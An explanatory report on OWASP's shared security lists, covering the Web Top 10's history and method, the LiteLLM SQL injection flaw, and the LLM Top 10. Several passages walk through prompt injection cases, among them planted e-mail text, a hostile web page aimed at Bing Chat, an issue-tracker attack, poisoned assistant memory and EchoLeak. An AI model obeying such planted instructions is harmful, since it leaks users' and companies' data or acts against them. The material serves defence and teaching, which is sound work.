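# Shared security reference lists for LLM applications and AI agents

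## What is a shared security list, and what does an entry contain?

A shared security reference list is a published, maintained set of named risks or flaws that many organisations use as a common starting point. The best known is the OWASP Top 10 (the Web Top 10 from here on), first published in 2003, which lists the ten most critical security risks to web applications. Its publisher, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, now issues two similar lists for artificial intelligence. The LLM Top 10 covers software built on large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind chatbots, and reached its third edition in August 2026. The Agentic Top 10, published in December 2025, covers AI agents, in which a model takes actions through other software. These lists give developers, testers and buyers the same names for what goes wrong and a first set of remedies.

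OWASP started in December 2001 and became a US non-profit in 2004. It counts more than 250 local chapters and over 275 active projects, which volunteers create and maintain. Under OWASP's *Project Policy* (2021), each project has two to five leaders, who serve as individuals, not for an employer. Anyone may contribute without becoming a member, and project documents must carry an open licence. A project committee and the foundation's staff oversee the projects. The board above them has seven people, whom the members elect for two-year terms, according to OWASP's *Global Board*.

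The GenAI Security Project produces both AI lists. Under the rules in OWASP's *Project Governance*, most proposals pass if nobody objects within 72 hours. When a vote is needed, everyone may speak, but only the project's initiative leads, core management team and own board cast binding votes. OWASP (2026) credits hundreds of AI security experts with contributing to the latest LLM Top 10.

### Four kinds of catalogue

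Security specialists keep several catalogues, which newcomers easily confuse because the same attack can appear in all of them. The catalogues differ in what a single entry represents.

Each entry in the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) catalogue is a vulnerability, meaning a specific flaw in a specific product. It has its own number so that vendors, customers and makers of scanning tools can be sure they are referring to the same flaw. An entry in CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration), which the American non-profit MITRE maintains, is a weakness, a general type of flaw that recurs across products. MITRE also runs ATT&CK, whose entries are techniques, things attackers do, such as sending a deceptive e-mail or breaking in through an internet-facing server. A technique need not involve a software flaw, since an attacker can also log in with a stolen password. ATLAS is the counterpart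 of ATT&CK for attacks on AI systems.

An entry in an OWASP Top 10 is a risk category. It groups many weaknesses under one name, and OWASP ranks it by how much it judges the risk to matter compared with the others. The 2025 edition of the Web Top 10 groups 248 of the 968 weaknesses then in MITRE's dictionary into ten categories, about 25 to a category. OWASP (2025) extracted nearly 220,000 CVE records to help score the risks. Ten names are few enough to teach in an afternoon, which is probably much of the format's appeal, but the categories leave out a good deal of detail about the individual weaknesses.

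### One flaw at three levels

One example is a 2026 flaw in LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that forwards requests from a company's programs to language model providers, using credentials it manages. Each request carries a key, which LiteLLM checked with a query in SQL, the standard database language. According to *CVE-2026-42208 Detail*, a page in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the code put the caller's key into the text of the query instead of passing it as a separate value, so a "key" containing SQL could change the query. An attacker without an account could therefore read the gateway's database, and perhaps alter it, and so reach the credentials. The flaw affects versions from 1.81.16 up to, but not including, 1.83.7.

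LiteLLM serves language models, but the flaw does not involve a model. This type of flaw is older than LiteLLM, and MITRE's references for it date back to a 1998 article.

A CVE number identifies a flaw precisely, but its entry can be published after attacks have begun. The CVE Program's *LiteLLM* (2026) record shows that GitHub, the code-hosting company, reserved the number on 25 April and published the entry on 8 May. On 30 April, ThaiCERT's *SQL Injection Vulnerability Found in LiteLLM* (2026) relayed a report from the security firm Sysdig, which had observed attempted attacks within about 36 hours of the flaw's appearance in a public advisory database. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on the day the CVE entry was published, and set 11 May as the deadline for action.

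GitHub also rated the severity 9.3 out of 10 and assigned the type CWE-89, SQL injection. The body that issued a record's number may assign the type, or CISA or the NVD's analysts may do so afterwards, and they do not always choose well. MITRE's *2025 methodology*, which explains how MITRE compiles its ranking of weaknesses, notes that a common mistake is to pick a type too abstract to act on.

MITRE's *CWE-89* describes a weakness in which a product builds an SQL command from outside input without neutralising the characters that have a meaning in SQL, so the database can treat data as commands. The usual fix is a parameterised query, in which the program sends the command with placeholders and supplies the values separately, so the database never reads a value as part of the command. Filtering the input is a weaker defence. MITRE gives the example of the surname O'Reilly, which contains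 an apostrophe, a character that also has a function in SQL. A filter that strips apostrophes reduces the danger but gets the customer's name wrong. MITRE also advises giving the program's database account only the rights it needs, which doesn't prevent an injection but limits what the attacker gains.

One level further up, CWE-89 belongs to the category "Injection", which is A05:2025 in the Web Top 10 and covers 38 weakness types. They range from cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a script to run in another visitor's browser, to SQL injection. OWASP describes cross-site scripting as frequent but low in impact, while SQL injection is rarer and more damaging. OWASP gives two reasons for grouping weaknesses. Some do not exist in every programming language, so a list of ten single types would be partly irrelevant to many teams. Several CWE numbers also often fit the same common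 flaw, so two testers may well label it differently.

Categories are defined more loosely than weaknesses. MITRE prohibits using *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A05:2025* as a label for actual vulnerabilities because categories are "informal organizational groupings" and "not weaknesses in themselves". The LiteLLM flaw is an instance of CWE-89, and it falls under the Injection category only because CWE-89 does.

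What a reader can do with each level depends on the reader's job.

| Level | Programmer | Tester | Manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-42208 | Upgrade LiteLLM to 1.83.7 or later | Find installed copies in the affected range | Attackers are using this flaw: patch at once or stop using the product |
| CWE-89, SQL injection | Use parameterised queries; restrict the database account | Run code analysis and database scanners; review by hand what they miss | An attacker could read, change or delete stored data: ask whether in-house and bought software is at risk |
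| A05:2025, Injection | Keep outside data apart from commands, whatever the language | Plan coverage of the 38 types that apply to the code in question | A heading for training, budgets and questions to suppliers |

A company that followed only the Web Top 10 would not have known in May 2026 that it needed to patch LiteLLM. If it had followed only the CVE feed, it would have patched LiteLLM promptly, but its programmers could still have made the same mistake later in their own code.

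### The parts of an entry

Each entry in the OWASP lists opens with a number and a name. The number gives the entry's rank and applies to one edition only. Injection, for example, was A03 in 2021 and became A05 in 2025, while CWE-89 (SQL injection) kept its number throughout. Citations therefore need to include the edition, as in A05:2025 or LLM01:2026.

A description comes next, explaining the risk and the conditions that expose an application to it. Example scenarios then illustrate how an attack would work, but they are not records of incidents. In *OWASP Top 10 A03:2021*, a copy of the Injection entry from the 2021 edition, the first scenario describes an application that builds something out of untrusted data, which is the general form of the LiteLLM mistake.

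The prevention advice in the same entry states its limits more openly than checklists usually do. It recommends checking input on the server but adds that this is "not a complete defense", because many applications have to accept special characters. It warns that programmers cannot make table and column names safe by escaping them (marking special characters so that the database reads them as plain text), a common problem in report-writing software. It also proposes a cap on the number of records a query can return, so that a successful injection discloses less. To judge how well an application is protected, a reader therefore has to distinguish the safeguards that stop an attack from those that only limit the damage.

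The entry ends with references to longer guides and to the matching weaknesses in CWE. The LLM Top 10 has much the same structure. According to OWASP (2026), it explains each risk, gives attack scenarios and mitigations, and maps the risk to CWE, ATLAS and the Agentic Top 10. A table that maps the entries of one list to those of another is called a crosswalk, and much of the practical work of combining lists depends on a good one.

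### LLM applications and AI agents

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. An LLM application is software that uses such a model as a component. For example, a help-desk page might search the company's manuals, give the model the relevant passages and the customer's question, and display the reply. The software decides what happens at each step, and the model writes the text.

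In an AI agent, the model chooses and carries out a series of actions through tools, which are functions it can call, for instance to send mail, run code or query a database. The help desk becomes an agent if the company lets its model look up orders, issue refunds and write to customers, and leaves the model to work out which of these a case requires. The earlier version could mislead a customer, who might notice the bad answer, but the agent can also issue a refund by mistake.

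OWASP has separate lists for LLM applications and AI agents. *OWASP LLM Top 10*, by the software vendor Respan, reports that the LLM Top 10 applies while the model is a component inside an application, and the Agentic Top 10 applies once the model has tools to call, memory that lasts between sessions, and downstream effects. The boundary is not sharp, since a chatbot that can search the web already has a tool, though few people would call it an agent for that reason. Respan adds that many real incidents fall on the boundary and that OWASP advises reading both lists.

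### How prompt injection works

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's or developer's. It ranks first in the 2026 LLM Top 10, as it did in the two earlier editions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

The name "prompt injection" comes from SQL injection. In both cases, a system treats data as instructions. But SQL has a strict grammar, and a parameterised query puts the user's value where the database will never read it as a command. A language model has no such place. Cyron Intel's *The OWASP LLM Top 10, Explained*, a vendor's introduction, describes how the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's message and any document the application has fetched all reach the model as one stream of tokens, the fragments of text that models process.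 Developers mark where each part begins and train models to put the system prompt ahead of fetched documents, so Cyron Intel overstates the problem when it gives all these tokens "equal standing". This training makes a model less likely to obey planted text but doesn't rule it out, and an attacker can keep trying different wordings until one works.

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user. For example, the developer may have instructed the model to discuss only the company's products or not to reveal certain information, and the attacker types a message designed to override that instruction. The attacker often gains access only to what the application can reach, but in a badly designed application this may include other customers' data.

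Indirect prompt injection involves an innocent user and an attacker who may never touch the application. Suppose that an assistant summarises a person's e-mail:

1. The attacker sends that person a message containing a passage addressed to the model, perhaps in a form that a human reader will not see.
2. The user asks the assistant for a summary of the morning's mail.
3. The application fetches the messages and places their text in the model's input, next to the user's request.
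4. The model treats the planted passage as part of what it has to do.

Prompt injection can also arrive through sources other than e-mail. CrowdStrike's *What is prompt injection?* lists retrieved documents, web pages, spreadsheets and tool results, and notes that hidden content and metadata can influence a model as well as visible text. Each source that makes an assistant more useful also gives strangers another place to put text that the assistant will read.

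The harm from the fourth step depends on what the model can do next. If it can only write a summary, the user gets a false or slanted one, possibly with a link to a hostile site. If it can also send mail, it may forward private messages to the attacker while the user sees an ordinary summary. No upgrade removes this weakness the way version 1.83.7 removed the flaw in LiteLLM. Prevention advice for prompt injection therefore has to rely on safeguards that contain the damage: fewer tools, narrower permissions, and a person's approval before the model does anything hard to undo.

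## How did the OWASP Top 10 become web security's common reference, and did it work?

The two AI lists follow a format that OWASP has used for web applications for more than twenty years. The Web Top 10 is therefore the longest record of what such a list can achieve and how other people use it.

OWASP published the first edition of the Top 10 on 13 January 2003, according to O'Reilly's *Common Vulnerabilities*. InternetNews' *Open Source Group Issues Top Ten Web Vulnerabilities* reported at the launch that OWASP wanted government and industry to concentrate on the most serious problems. OWASP argued that firewalls were little help because an attack on a web application travels inside an ordinary web request, which a firewall has to let through. The flaws were also "surprisingly common", and attackers could exploit them without much skill or special tools.

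### Which categories lasted

A developer today would recognise most of the 2003 list. The table shows how the main subjects ranked in six of the eight editions. Two numbers mean OWASP had split the subject, and a dash means the subject had no category of its own.

| Subject | 2004 | 2007 | 2013 | 2017 | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | 2 | 4, 10 | 4, 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Misconfiguration | 10 | – | 5 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
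| Outdated components, later supply chain | – | – | 9 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Cryptography and exposed data | 8 | 8, 9 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Injection | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Cross-site scripting | 4 | 1 | 3 | 7 | in Injection | in Injection |
| Authentication | 3 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Cross-site request forgery | – | 5 | 8 | – | in access control | in access control |
| Logging | – | – | – | 10 | 9 | 9 |
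| Error handling | 7 | 6 | – | – | – | 10 |

Access control is the part of a program that decides what each user may see and do. It is broken if, for example, a customer can open someone else's invoice by changing a number in the page's address. In cross-site request forgery (CSRF), a hostile web page makes a visitor's browser send a command to another site where the visitor is logged in, such as a bank. The bank carries out the command because it comes from the visitor's own browser.

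The 2004 edition changed little. OWASP (2004) added denial of service, meaning attacks that overload an application until nobody can use it, and merged remote administration flaws into access control to make room. OWASP (2007) completely rewrote the list and dropped four categories. It removed unvalidated input because that problem lay behind many of the other entries. It removed buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory, because they mostly concern languages such as C and other security groups already covered them. Denial of service and insecure configuration were dropped because they ranked too low in that year's data.

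Insecure configuration soon returned to the list and now ranks second, so leaving it out looks like a mistake. OWASP probably omitted it because it had taken its ranking from CVE records. MITRE's *Vulnerability Type Distributions in CVE* notes that these records cover only distributed software, not custom software on a particular site, so a company that leaves its own server open to strangers doesn't get a CVE number for it.

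Since then the categories have mostly grown. In *OWASP Top 10 2025 – A Pentester's Perspective*, Dominik Holzapfel (2026), who tests web applications for the security firm NVISO, counts 12 categories added over the list's life and only 7 removed, the last in 2017. Holzapfel points out that OWASP has made room by merging categories. It merged cross-site scripting into Injection in 2021. It also moved XML external entities (XXE) into misconfiguration that year, according to *OWASP Top 10 (2021)*, a copy of that edition's text. XXE, a flaw in which a program reading a document follows references in it to internal files, had entered the list at number four only one edition earlier. Half of the categories now cover more than 30 weakness types each.

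A flaw that disappears from the Top 10's headings has rarely disappeared from the web. Sean Wright of the training firm Immersive Labs found that every item from the 2017 edition was still in the 2021 edition, either under its own name or inside a new category, according to SC Media's *Cheat sheet the new OWASP Top 10*.

People draw opposite lessons from the list's stability. The computer scientist David Bader, quoted in *OWASP Top 10 tackles supply chain risk* (2025), takes it as evidence that the community "correctly identified the persistent problems". Jeff Williams, one of the list's originators, sounded less pleased in Avast's *Here are OWASP's top 10 vulnerabilities in 2021*, saying that "not much has changed in terms of the actual exploits". Bader is probably right that the list picked persistent problems. But stability is weak evidence of success, because we would expect a list that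 worked to lose some entries, and categories this broad can hardly ever be dropped. OWASP could remove injection, for example, only after finding almost no trace of the 38 types it covers.

### How OWASP compiles an edition

OWASP has relied more on test data over the years, but never on data alone. For the 2007 list, it started from MITRE's counts of publicly reported flaws. Sylvan von Stuppe (2007), reviewing the draft in *OWASP Top 10 2007 Update RC1*, was glad that most entries now came from those counts and not "from some list from somebody's head". But OWASP put CSRF fifth, although it ranked 36th in the raw count. That judgement was defensible. Only 5 of the 6,944 CVE records for 2006 concerned CSRF, but professional testers kept finding it in their clients' applications, and tools could not easily detect it. MITRE suspected that other researchers weren't looking for it.

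From 2010, according to its *Top 10 2013/ProjectMethodology*, OWASP scored each risk on four factors: how common the flaw is, how easily attackers discover it, how easily they exploit it, and how much technical damage follows. Each factor got one to three points, except that cross-site scripting got four for how common it was. Only the first factor was based on data, which seven companies, including HP and Veracode, supplied for 2013, and OWASP relied on professional opinion for the other three.

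Practitioners objected to the April 2017 first draft of the next edition, partly over vendor influence, and OWASP had to issue another, according to Infosec Institute's *OWASP top 10 application security risks*. For the final version, OWASP (2017) used more than 40 data submissions, covering over 100,000 applications, and a survey of over 500 people.

OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025) explains the current method, which has five main steps:

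1. OWASP asks for data. For each year from 2021, contributors report how many applications they tested and how many had at least one instance of a given weakness type.
2. OWASP works out the incidence rate, the share of tested applications that have the weakness. If contributors tested 200,000 applications for a flaw and found it in 4,000, the rate is 2%, whether each of them had one instance or a thousand. Counting instances would distort the picture, because tools log every repetition while human testers tend to report a flaw once.
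3. The team groups weakness types into categories, by root cause where it can. Misconfiguration is a cause and exposed data a symptom, and advice on fixing things has to address the cause. No category may hold more than 40 types. The grouping took several months, and OWASP admits that it could have gone on for several more.
4. OWASP adds scores for exploitability and technical impact. These come from CVE records, most of which carry severity ratings under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS).
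5. It ranks 12 candidate categories on the data, takes eight of the ten places from that ranking, and lets a survey of practitioners decide the other two.

The fourth step takes some arithmetic because the CVE records carry ratings from different versions of CVSS. For each weakness type, OWASP computes a weighted average of this form:

score = p × (average under version 3) + (1 − p) × (average under version 2)

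Here p is the share of records with a version 3 rating. If three quarters of a weakness's records have version 3 exploitability scores averaging 2.8, and the rest have only version 2 scores averaging 3.2, the result is 2.9. The versions are not quite comparable because impact scores run almost 1.5 points higher under version 3, so a weakness with mostly old records will look somewhat milder than it should. OWASP left out version 4, which no longer easily yields exploitability and impact scores. OWASP also no longer scores how easily attackers discover a flaw, a change that SecurityWeek noted in the 2021 edition.

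Contributors supplied data on over 2.8 million applications for the 2025 list, up from more than 500,000 for 2021. The data covered 589 weakness types, up from almost 400 in 2021 and about 30 in 2017. For the severity scores, OWASP had roughly 175,000 CVE records with a weakness type attached, up from 125,000.

The resulting order does not follow frequency. Cryptographic Failures ranks fourth with an average incidence of 3.80%, below Security Misconfiguration, which ranks second with 3.00%. Software Supply Chain Failures covers compromised or outdated components and the systems that build and distribute software. *What Changed in OWASP Top 10 2025 and Recommendations for Each Category* (2026), by Qualys, a vendor of scanning tools, gives this category the highest incidence, 5.19%, yet OWASP reports that it has the fewest occurrences in the data. Both can be true if few contributors test for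 these failures but often find them when they do.

OWASP's figures for Broken Access Control, the top category, are easy to misread. OWASP writes that on average 3.73% of tested applications had one or more of the category's 40 weaknesses. It has also written that 100% of tested applications had some form of broken access control, a line that Resilient Cyber's *The OWASP Top 10 Gets Modernized* quotes with astonishment. OWASP's score table, which the blogger rprescottstearns (2026) copies in *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks*, helps clarify these figures. It lists an average incidence of 3.74%, a maximum incidence of 20.15%, and a maximum test coverage of 100%.

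The most common access control flaw turned up in about a fifth of the applications tested for it. The share of applications with any access control flaw must therefore be a good deal higher than 3.73%, which is almost certainly an average across weakness types. The 100% probably comes from the coverage figure, which measures how many applications were tested, not how many failed. People who quote either number as the share of insecure applications are likely to be wrong.

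The sample also doesn't represent the web as a whole. Twelve named organisations and several anonymous ones contributed to the 2025 data, and most of the named ones sell security testing or protection. Contrast Security, itself a contributor, counted 12 application security companies among the 13 organisations that supplied data for 2021. The customers who pay these companies for testing may be more careful than the average business, or may have had a security scare.

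OWASP reserves two places for the survey because testing lags behind attackers. Discovering a new kind of flaw, working out how to test for it and building the test into tools can take years, and tools may never be able to test for some risks. OWASP expects, for example, that poor logging will always be underrepresented in the data, and survey respondents have again voted it onto the list. They also voted overwhelmingly for supply chain failures as a top concern. The survey is small, though, with nearly 450 respondents in 2021 according to Contrast Security. Radboud University's lecture slides, *OWASP Top Ten*, give the honourable mentions for 2025 as lack of application resilience, memory corruption and AI-assisted coding.

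### From awareness document to requirement

In the 2007 edition, OWASP asked readers not to adopt the list as a policy or standard "without talking to us first", but many already had. OWASP's *Top 10 2004* (2004) reported that the US Federal Trade Commission strongly recommended the list to all companies and told them to make sure their partners used it too. The US Defense Information Systems Agency had named it among the key practices for certifying military systems. British Telecom, IBM Global Services and Samsung SDS used it, and two American universities taught it. This account is OWASP's own and partly an advertisement, but the card industry's rules confirm its most important claim.

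Businesses that accept payment cards have to follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), usually under their contracts with banks. The blogger singhshardul (2007), in *Application Security*, reproduces the July 2007 text of the standard's requirement 6.5. Companies had to develop web applications according to secure coding guidelines "such as the Open Web Application Security Project guidelines" and prevent a list of common flaws. The first seven flaws match the first seven categories of OWASP's 2004 Top 10, in the same order and almost the same words.

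Including the list in the payment card rules made it binding on many businesses that had never chosen it, but also kept an old edition in force. OWASP removed unvalidated input and buffer overflows from the list in 2007, but both were still in the card rules that summer.

Later versions of the card standard handled this better. Version 3.2.1 required companies to train developers at least once a year and follow current best practices, citing OWASP's guide as one of several examples, according to Cloudaware's *6.5 Address common coding vulnerabilities in software-development processes*. The June 2024 version, the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), requires companies to test changes to their own software against requirement 6.2.4 before putting them into use. Wizer's *PCI DSS 4.0 For Developers*, a training vendor's summary, reduces that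 requirement to knowing the most common types of attack and writing code that defends against them.

Stanford University's *Software Development Secure Coding Guidelines and Training Policy*, for example, requires developers who work on the university's card systems to take secure coding training every year and submit a checklist as evidence that they completed it. An auditor can verify the checklist, but establishing whether the training improves the developers' code is much harder, and the rule doesn't require it.

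Tool makers also adapted. HCL Software's *OWASP Top 10 2025 report* describes a report its AppScan scanner can produce, which groups findings under OWASP's ten headings. Perforce's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) Requirement Enforcement* shows which parts of requirement 6.5 its code scanner enforces for each programming language. The scanner's 2024 release still used the card standard's 2018 text. For compliance staff, the Secure Controls Framework's 52-page *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) OWASP Top 10* (2026) maps the 2025 list to a catalogue of security controls.

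In its notes on the 2013 edition, OWASP gave the Top 10's wide adoption as one reason for updating it every three years. It said a yearly edition would force the many organisations and tools that follow the list to realign every year. The gap between editions has since grown to four years.

By 2017 OWASP itself called the Top 10 the "de facto application security standard" and said it had written the recommendations "in a testable way" to help people adopt the list. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how language models affect web security, still applies that label to OWASP's work. Andrew van der Stock, who led the 2007 edition and later ran the OWASP Foundation, has publicly regretted the list's use as a standard. It "succeeded at being an awareness document, but it also got adopted as the ...", van der Stock told the consultancy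 Pivot Point Security (2020), explaining that ten items look manageable, so people conclude that they need nothing more.

### The standard that testers can use

OWASP recommends its Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS) to people who want a real standard. In *How to use the OWASP Top 10 as a standard*, OWASP explains that the Top 10 describes risks, and that testers cannot easily check for all of them. Most forms of testing cannot detect Insecure Design, one of the ten risks. A code scanner can detect that a program keeps no logs, but it may be unable to tell whether existing logs capture the events that matter. A penetration tester, who attacks the application as an outsider would, often works on a test copy that nobody is monitoring, and so learns little about whether the alarms work.

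According to OWASP's project page, the ASVS is meant to even out the coverage and rigour of the security testing on the market. It consists of requirements that a reviewer can mark as met or not met. In the case of the LiteLLM flaw, the developers could have learnt from the Top 10 that injection is a serious risk and that parameterised queries prevent it, whereas a verification requirement would oblige somebody to confirm that every database query in the product uses them. arc42's *OWASP Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS)* lists 17 chapters, on subjects as specific as login tokens and browser video calls, and notes that purchasing departments cite the standard in tenders and contracts to set a minimum level of security.

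The ASVS has three levels. Level 1 is the minimum for any application and covers flaws that are easy to discover, including those in the Top 10. In comments quoted by Pivot Point Security, Van der Stock recommended starting at Level 2 for software that can "kill people, or run the economy" and reserved Level 3 for uses such as military command systems.

OWASP's guidance recommends the Top 10 without reservation only for raising awareness. It rates the list as entry level for training and as the "bare minimum" for coding rules, code review and penetration tests. It recommends the ASVS without reservation for nearly all of these uses. OWASP also discourages vendors from claiming that a tool covers the whole Top 10, because no tool can. A clean Top 10 report from a scanner therefore means only that the scanner found none of the problems it can detect.

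Buyers still ask for penetration tests "according to the Top 10", which Holzapfel calls as ill-advised to request as to offer. NVISO bases its own assessments on the ASVS. But the Top 10 is easier for managers to use, because they can read its ten headings before a meeting and are unlikely to read the ASVS's 17 chapters.

### Did web applications get safer?

It is much easier to document that people adopted the list than that it reduced flaws. The public record for the first few years looks discouraging. MITRE sorted CVE records by type of flaw, and its counts cover the years on either side of the first edition:

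| Flaw type | 2001 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All CVE records | 1,432 | 1,190 | 6,944 |
| Cross-site scripting | 31 (2.2%) | 89 (7.5%) | 1,282 (18.5%) |
| SQL injection | 6 (0.4%) | 36 (3.0%) | 944 (13.6%) |
| Buffer overflow | 279 (19.5%) | 268 (22.5%) | 541 (7.8%) |

In the three years after OWASP first published the list, yearly reports of cross-site scripting rose about fourteenfold and reports of SQL injection about twenty-sixfold. These increases don't prove that the list failed. MITRE attributed much of the rise to the many free web applications written by inexperienced programmers, which beginners could easily test by typing a quotation mark or a bit of script into a form. More reports may simply mean that more people were looking, and the list itself could have prompted some of them to look. A flaw's share of all reports is no more reliable as a measure, since buffer overflows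 fell from first place to fourth in the ranking while the number of reports doubled. MITRE called its data "inconclusive" on whether software had become more secure.

The counts also leave out the custom websites that much of OWASP's audience was building. Banks and shops could have made their sites much more secure without changing the counts.

Two decades later, the OWASP Top 10 has not eradicated the flaws it is best known for. They still top MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), with cross-site scripting first, SQL injection second and CSRF third. The ranking is based on 39,080 CVE records from June 2024 to June 2025, according to MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025). But it only compares weaknesses with one another, so it cannot show how many applications have them. If every kind of flaw had become half as common, the ranking would look much the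 same.

Tests of actual applications are better evidence of whether the list worked. The clearest case is CSRF, which OWASP dropped in 2017 because many frameworks had built-in defences and testers found it in only 5% of applications. (OWASP also dropped unvalidated redirects, which let an attacker use a trusted site's link to send people to a hostile site and were found in about 8%.) Programmers build applications on a framework's ready-made code, so a defence inside it works even if they have never heard of the flaw. OWASP had moved CSRF up the list in 2007, when hardly anyone was reporting it, and the publicity may plausibly have led some framework developers to act. They may also have acted anyway, since MITRE was citing web security expert Jeremiah Grossman's description of CSRF as a "sleeping giant" in the same period.

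Comparisons between editions are unreliable, as the figures for misconfiguration show. *OWASP Top 10 Web Application Security Risks*, which reproduces the text of the 2021 edition, gives an average incidence of 4.5%. The 2025 figure was a third lower, at 3.00%, yet OWASP moved the category up from fifth to second and wrote that misconfigurations were more prevalent in the new data. The contributors and the set of weakness types in the category had both changed between the two editions. Adding rare types to a category lowers its average even if no application has changed.

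Changes in rank give a better clue to what has been reducing flaws. Injection and access control have both been on the list since 2003, with much the same publicity, training and card-industry pressure. Since 2017, injection has fallen from first to fifth and access control has risen from fifth to first. Holzapfel's explanation is that programmers now rarely write their own code for storing data or displaying pages. They use frameworks that do both safely, so introducing SQL injection or cross-site scripting "almost requires additional effort". A framework can't supply the rules for which employee may see which salary, so programmers still have to write custom access control logic correctly.

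OWASP attributes an apparent fall in authentication failures to standard authentication frameworks. If awareness were the main cause, access control should have improved along with the others. This suggests, though not conclusively, that frameworks rather than the list were the direct cause. Ranks are relative, and OWASP has enlarged the access control category. The list may still have helped indirectly if framework developers took their priorities from it.

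A change in browser behaviour can also raise or lower the number of exploitable sites, even if no developer changes their code. MITRE noted in its 2006 analysis that some browsers tried to repair malformed pages, which could revive an attack that a site's filter had missed.

The data behind the list depends on what scanners can detect as well as on which flaws exist. XML external entities (XXE) entered the list in 2017 mainly because of data from source code analysis tools, which could detect it. Vendors then build tests and reports around the ten categories, and some of them supply data for the next edition. Security Magazine names HCL Technologies and Veracode among the data donors for 2021. Vendors will probably test more for categories already on the list, so those categories will appear more often in the data.

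Developers can know about the list without acting on it. In a December 2005 post to a security mailing list, *New OWASP project*, Justin (2005) wrote that most application developers had heard of OWASP but had never heard of the card standard. This is one person's impression, and developers who recognise the name may still be unable to spot an injection flaw in their own code. Van der Stock considered the list valuable for awareness but "a bit of a fail" overall, according to Pivot Point Security's notes on the same podcast conversation.

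Isolating the list's own effect would require comparing similar development teams, some trained on the Top 10 and some not, using the same frameworks and the same tests before and after. OWASP's incidence rates cannot provide this comparison because they combine adopters with non-adopters and cover different applications in each edition.

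## What does the list for LLM applications cover?

OWASP published the first LLM Top 10 in 2023, within a year of ChatGPT's release. The second edition, labelled 2025, is dated 18 November 2024, and the third came out in August 2026. OWASP counted more than 10,000 downloads of the third edition in its first 48 hours.

The release date is uncertain. OWASP dates its download page 3 August, while Infosecurity Magazine gives 4 August. Eric (2026) noted in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, a post on a Taiwanese site for programmers, that the document's cover first showed 4 August and that OWASP had changed the date inside the document to "pending" by 12 August. That day, OWASP's main page for the list still presented the 2025 edition as the latest. Anyone who looked there for the current list would have found the old numbers, which differ for eight of the ten risks.

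### Three editions compared

The table uses the 2026 names and gives the earlier name where OWASP changed it. The 2023 names are from version 1.1. CrowdStrike's *OWASP Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications* covers each entry in that version.

| Risk | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | 8 | 6 | 3 |
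| Supply chain | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Data and model poisoning | 3 (training data poisoning) | 4 | 5 |
| Unbounded consumption | 4 (model denial of service), 10 (model theft) | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 9 (overreliance) | 9 | 7 |
| Hidden context exposure | – | 7 (system prompt leakage) | 8 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | – | 8 | 9 |
| Improper output handling | 2 (insecure output handling) | 5 | 10 |
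| Insecure plugin design | 7 | merged into other entries | – |

Most of the changes came in the 2025 edition, which added two subjects and merged several old ones. SecureLayer7's *OWASP Top 10 LLM And GenAI Security Risks And Preventions [2026]* also counts excessive agency among the 2025 additions, but excessive agency was already eighth on the 2023 list. The 2026 edition kept all ten categories, renamed one and reordered eight, using a practitioner vote and, for the first time, incident records.

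SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* links the changes to the growing use of agents and of retrieval, in which an application looks up documents for the model to read. The new ranking fits the growth of agents well but the growth of retrieval less well, since the entry devoted to retrieval, vector and embedding weaknesses, fell one place.

### LLM01: Prompt injection

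OWASP's definition of prompt injection, as Infosecurity Magazine reports it, includes input from legitimate users as well as attackers if it changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. People worry more about the attacks, which began early. Willison's *Indirect Prompt Injection on Bing Chat* described one against Microsoft's chatbot, which could read the web page open in a user's browser if the user allowed it. Researchers showed that text planted in such a page could make the chatbot try to trick the user into revealing personal details.

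*なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), a column by the Japanese IT company NTTデータ先端技術, quotes an example from the 2026 edition that is better suited to the workplace. An attacker writes into a channel that a company trusts but almost anyone can use, such as an issue tracker (a shared list of bug reports) or a support form. An employee then asks an assistant to go through the new entries. Because the assistant works with the employee's credentials, the planted text can make it copy private code or dump a database, which the attacker could not have done directly.

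According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the security vendor Invicti's reading of the document, OWASP has also widened the entry to cover instructions hidden in images, audio or video, which a filter that checks only typed text will miss. The entry now also covers injections that persist after a conversation ends. Suppose an assistant keeps notes about its user, and instructions on a web page cause it to note that all invoices should go to a new address. The assistant will read that note again in later chats, so closing the current one doesn't help. Cleaning up requires searching the stored memory as well as blocking the page.

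The main safeguard is containment: few permissions, and a person's approval for high-risk actions.

### LLM02: Sensitive information disclosure

An application discloses sensitive information when it gives confidential data to someone who has no right to it. The data may come from a customer database, from documents the application retrieved, or from users who typed in passwords and personal details that were later used as training data.

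*OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)* (Ramdan, 2025) illustrates the list with attack cases, including EchoLeak, an exploit against Microsoft 365 Copilot. The attacker only had to send an e-mail. When the recipient later asked Copilot about something else, the assistant could pick up the e-mail along with other material and leak company data, without the recipient clicking on anything. Like many real cases, EchoLeak belongs under more than one heading, because it started with prompt injection and ended in disclosure.

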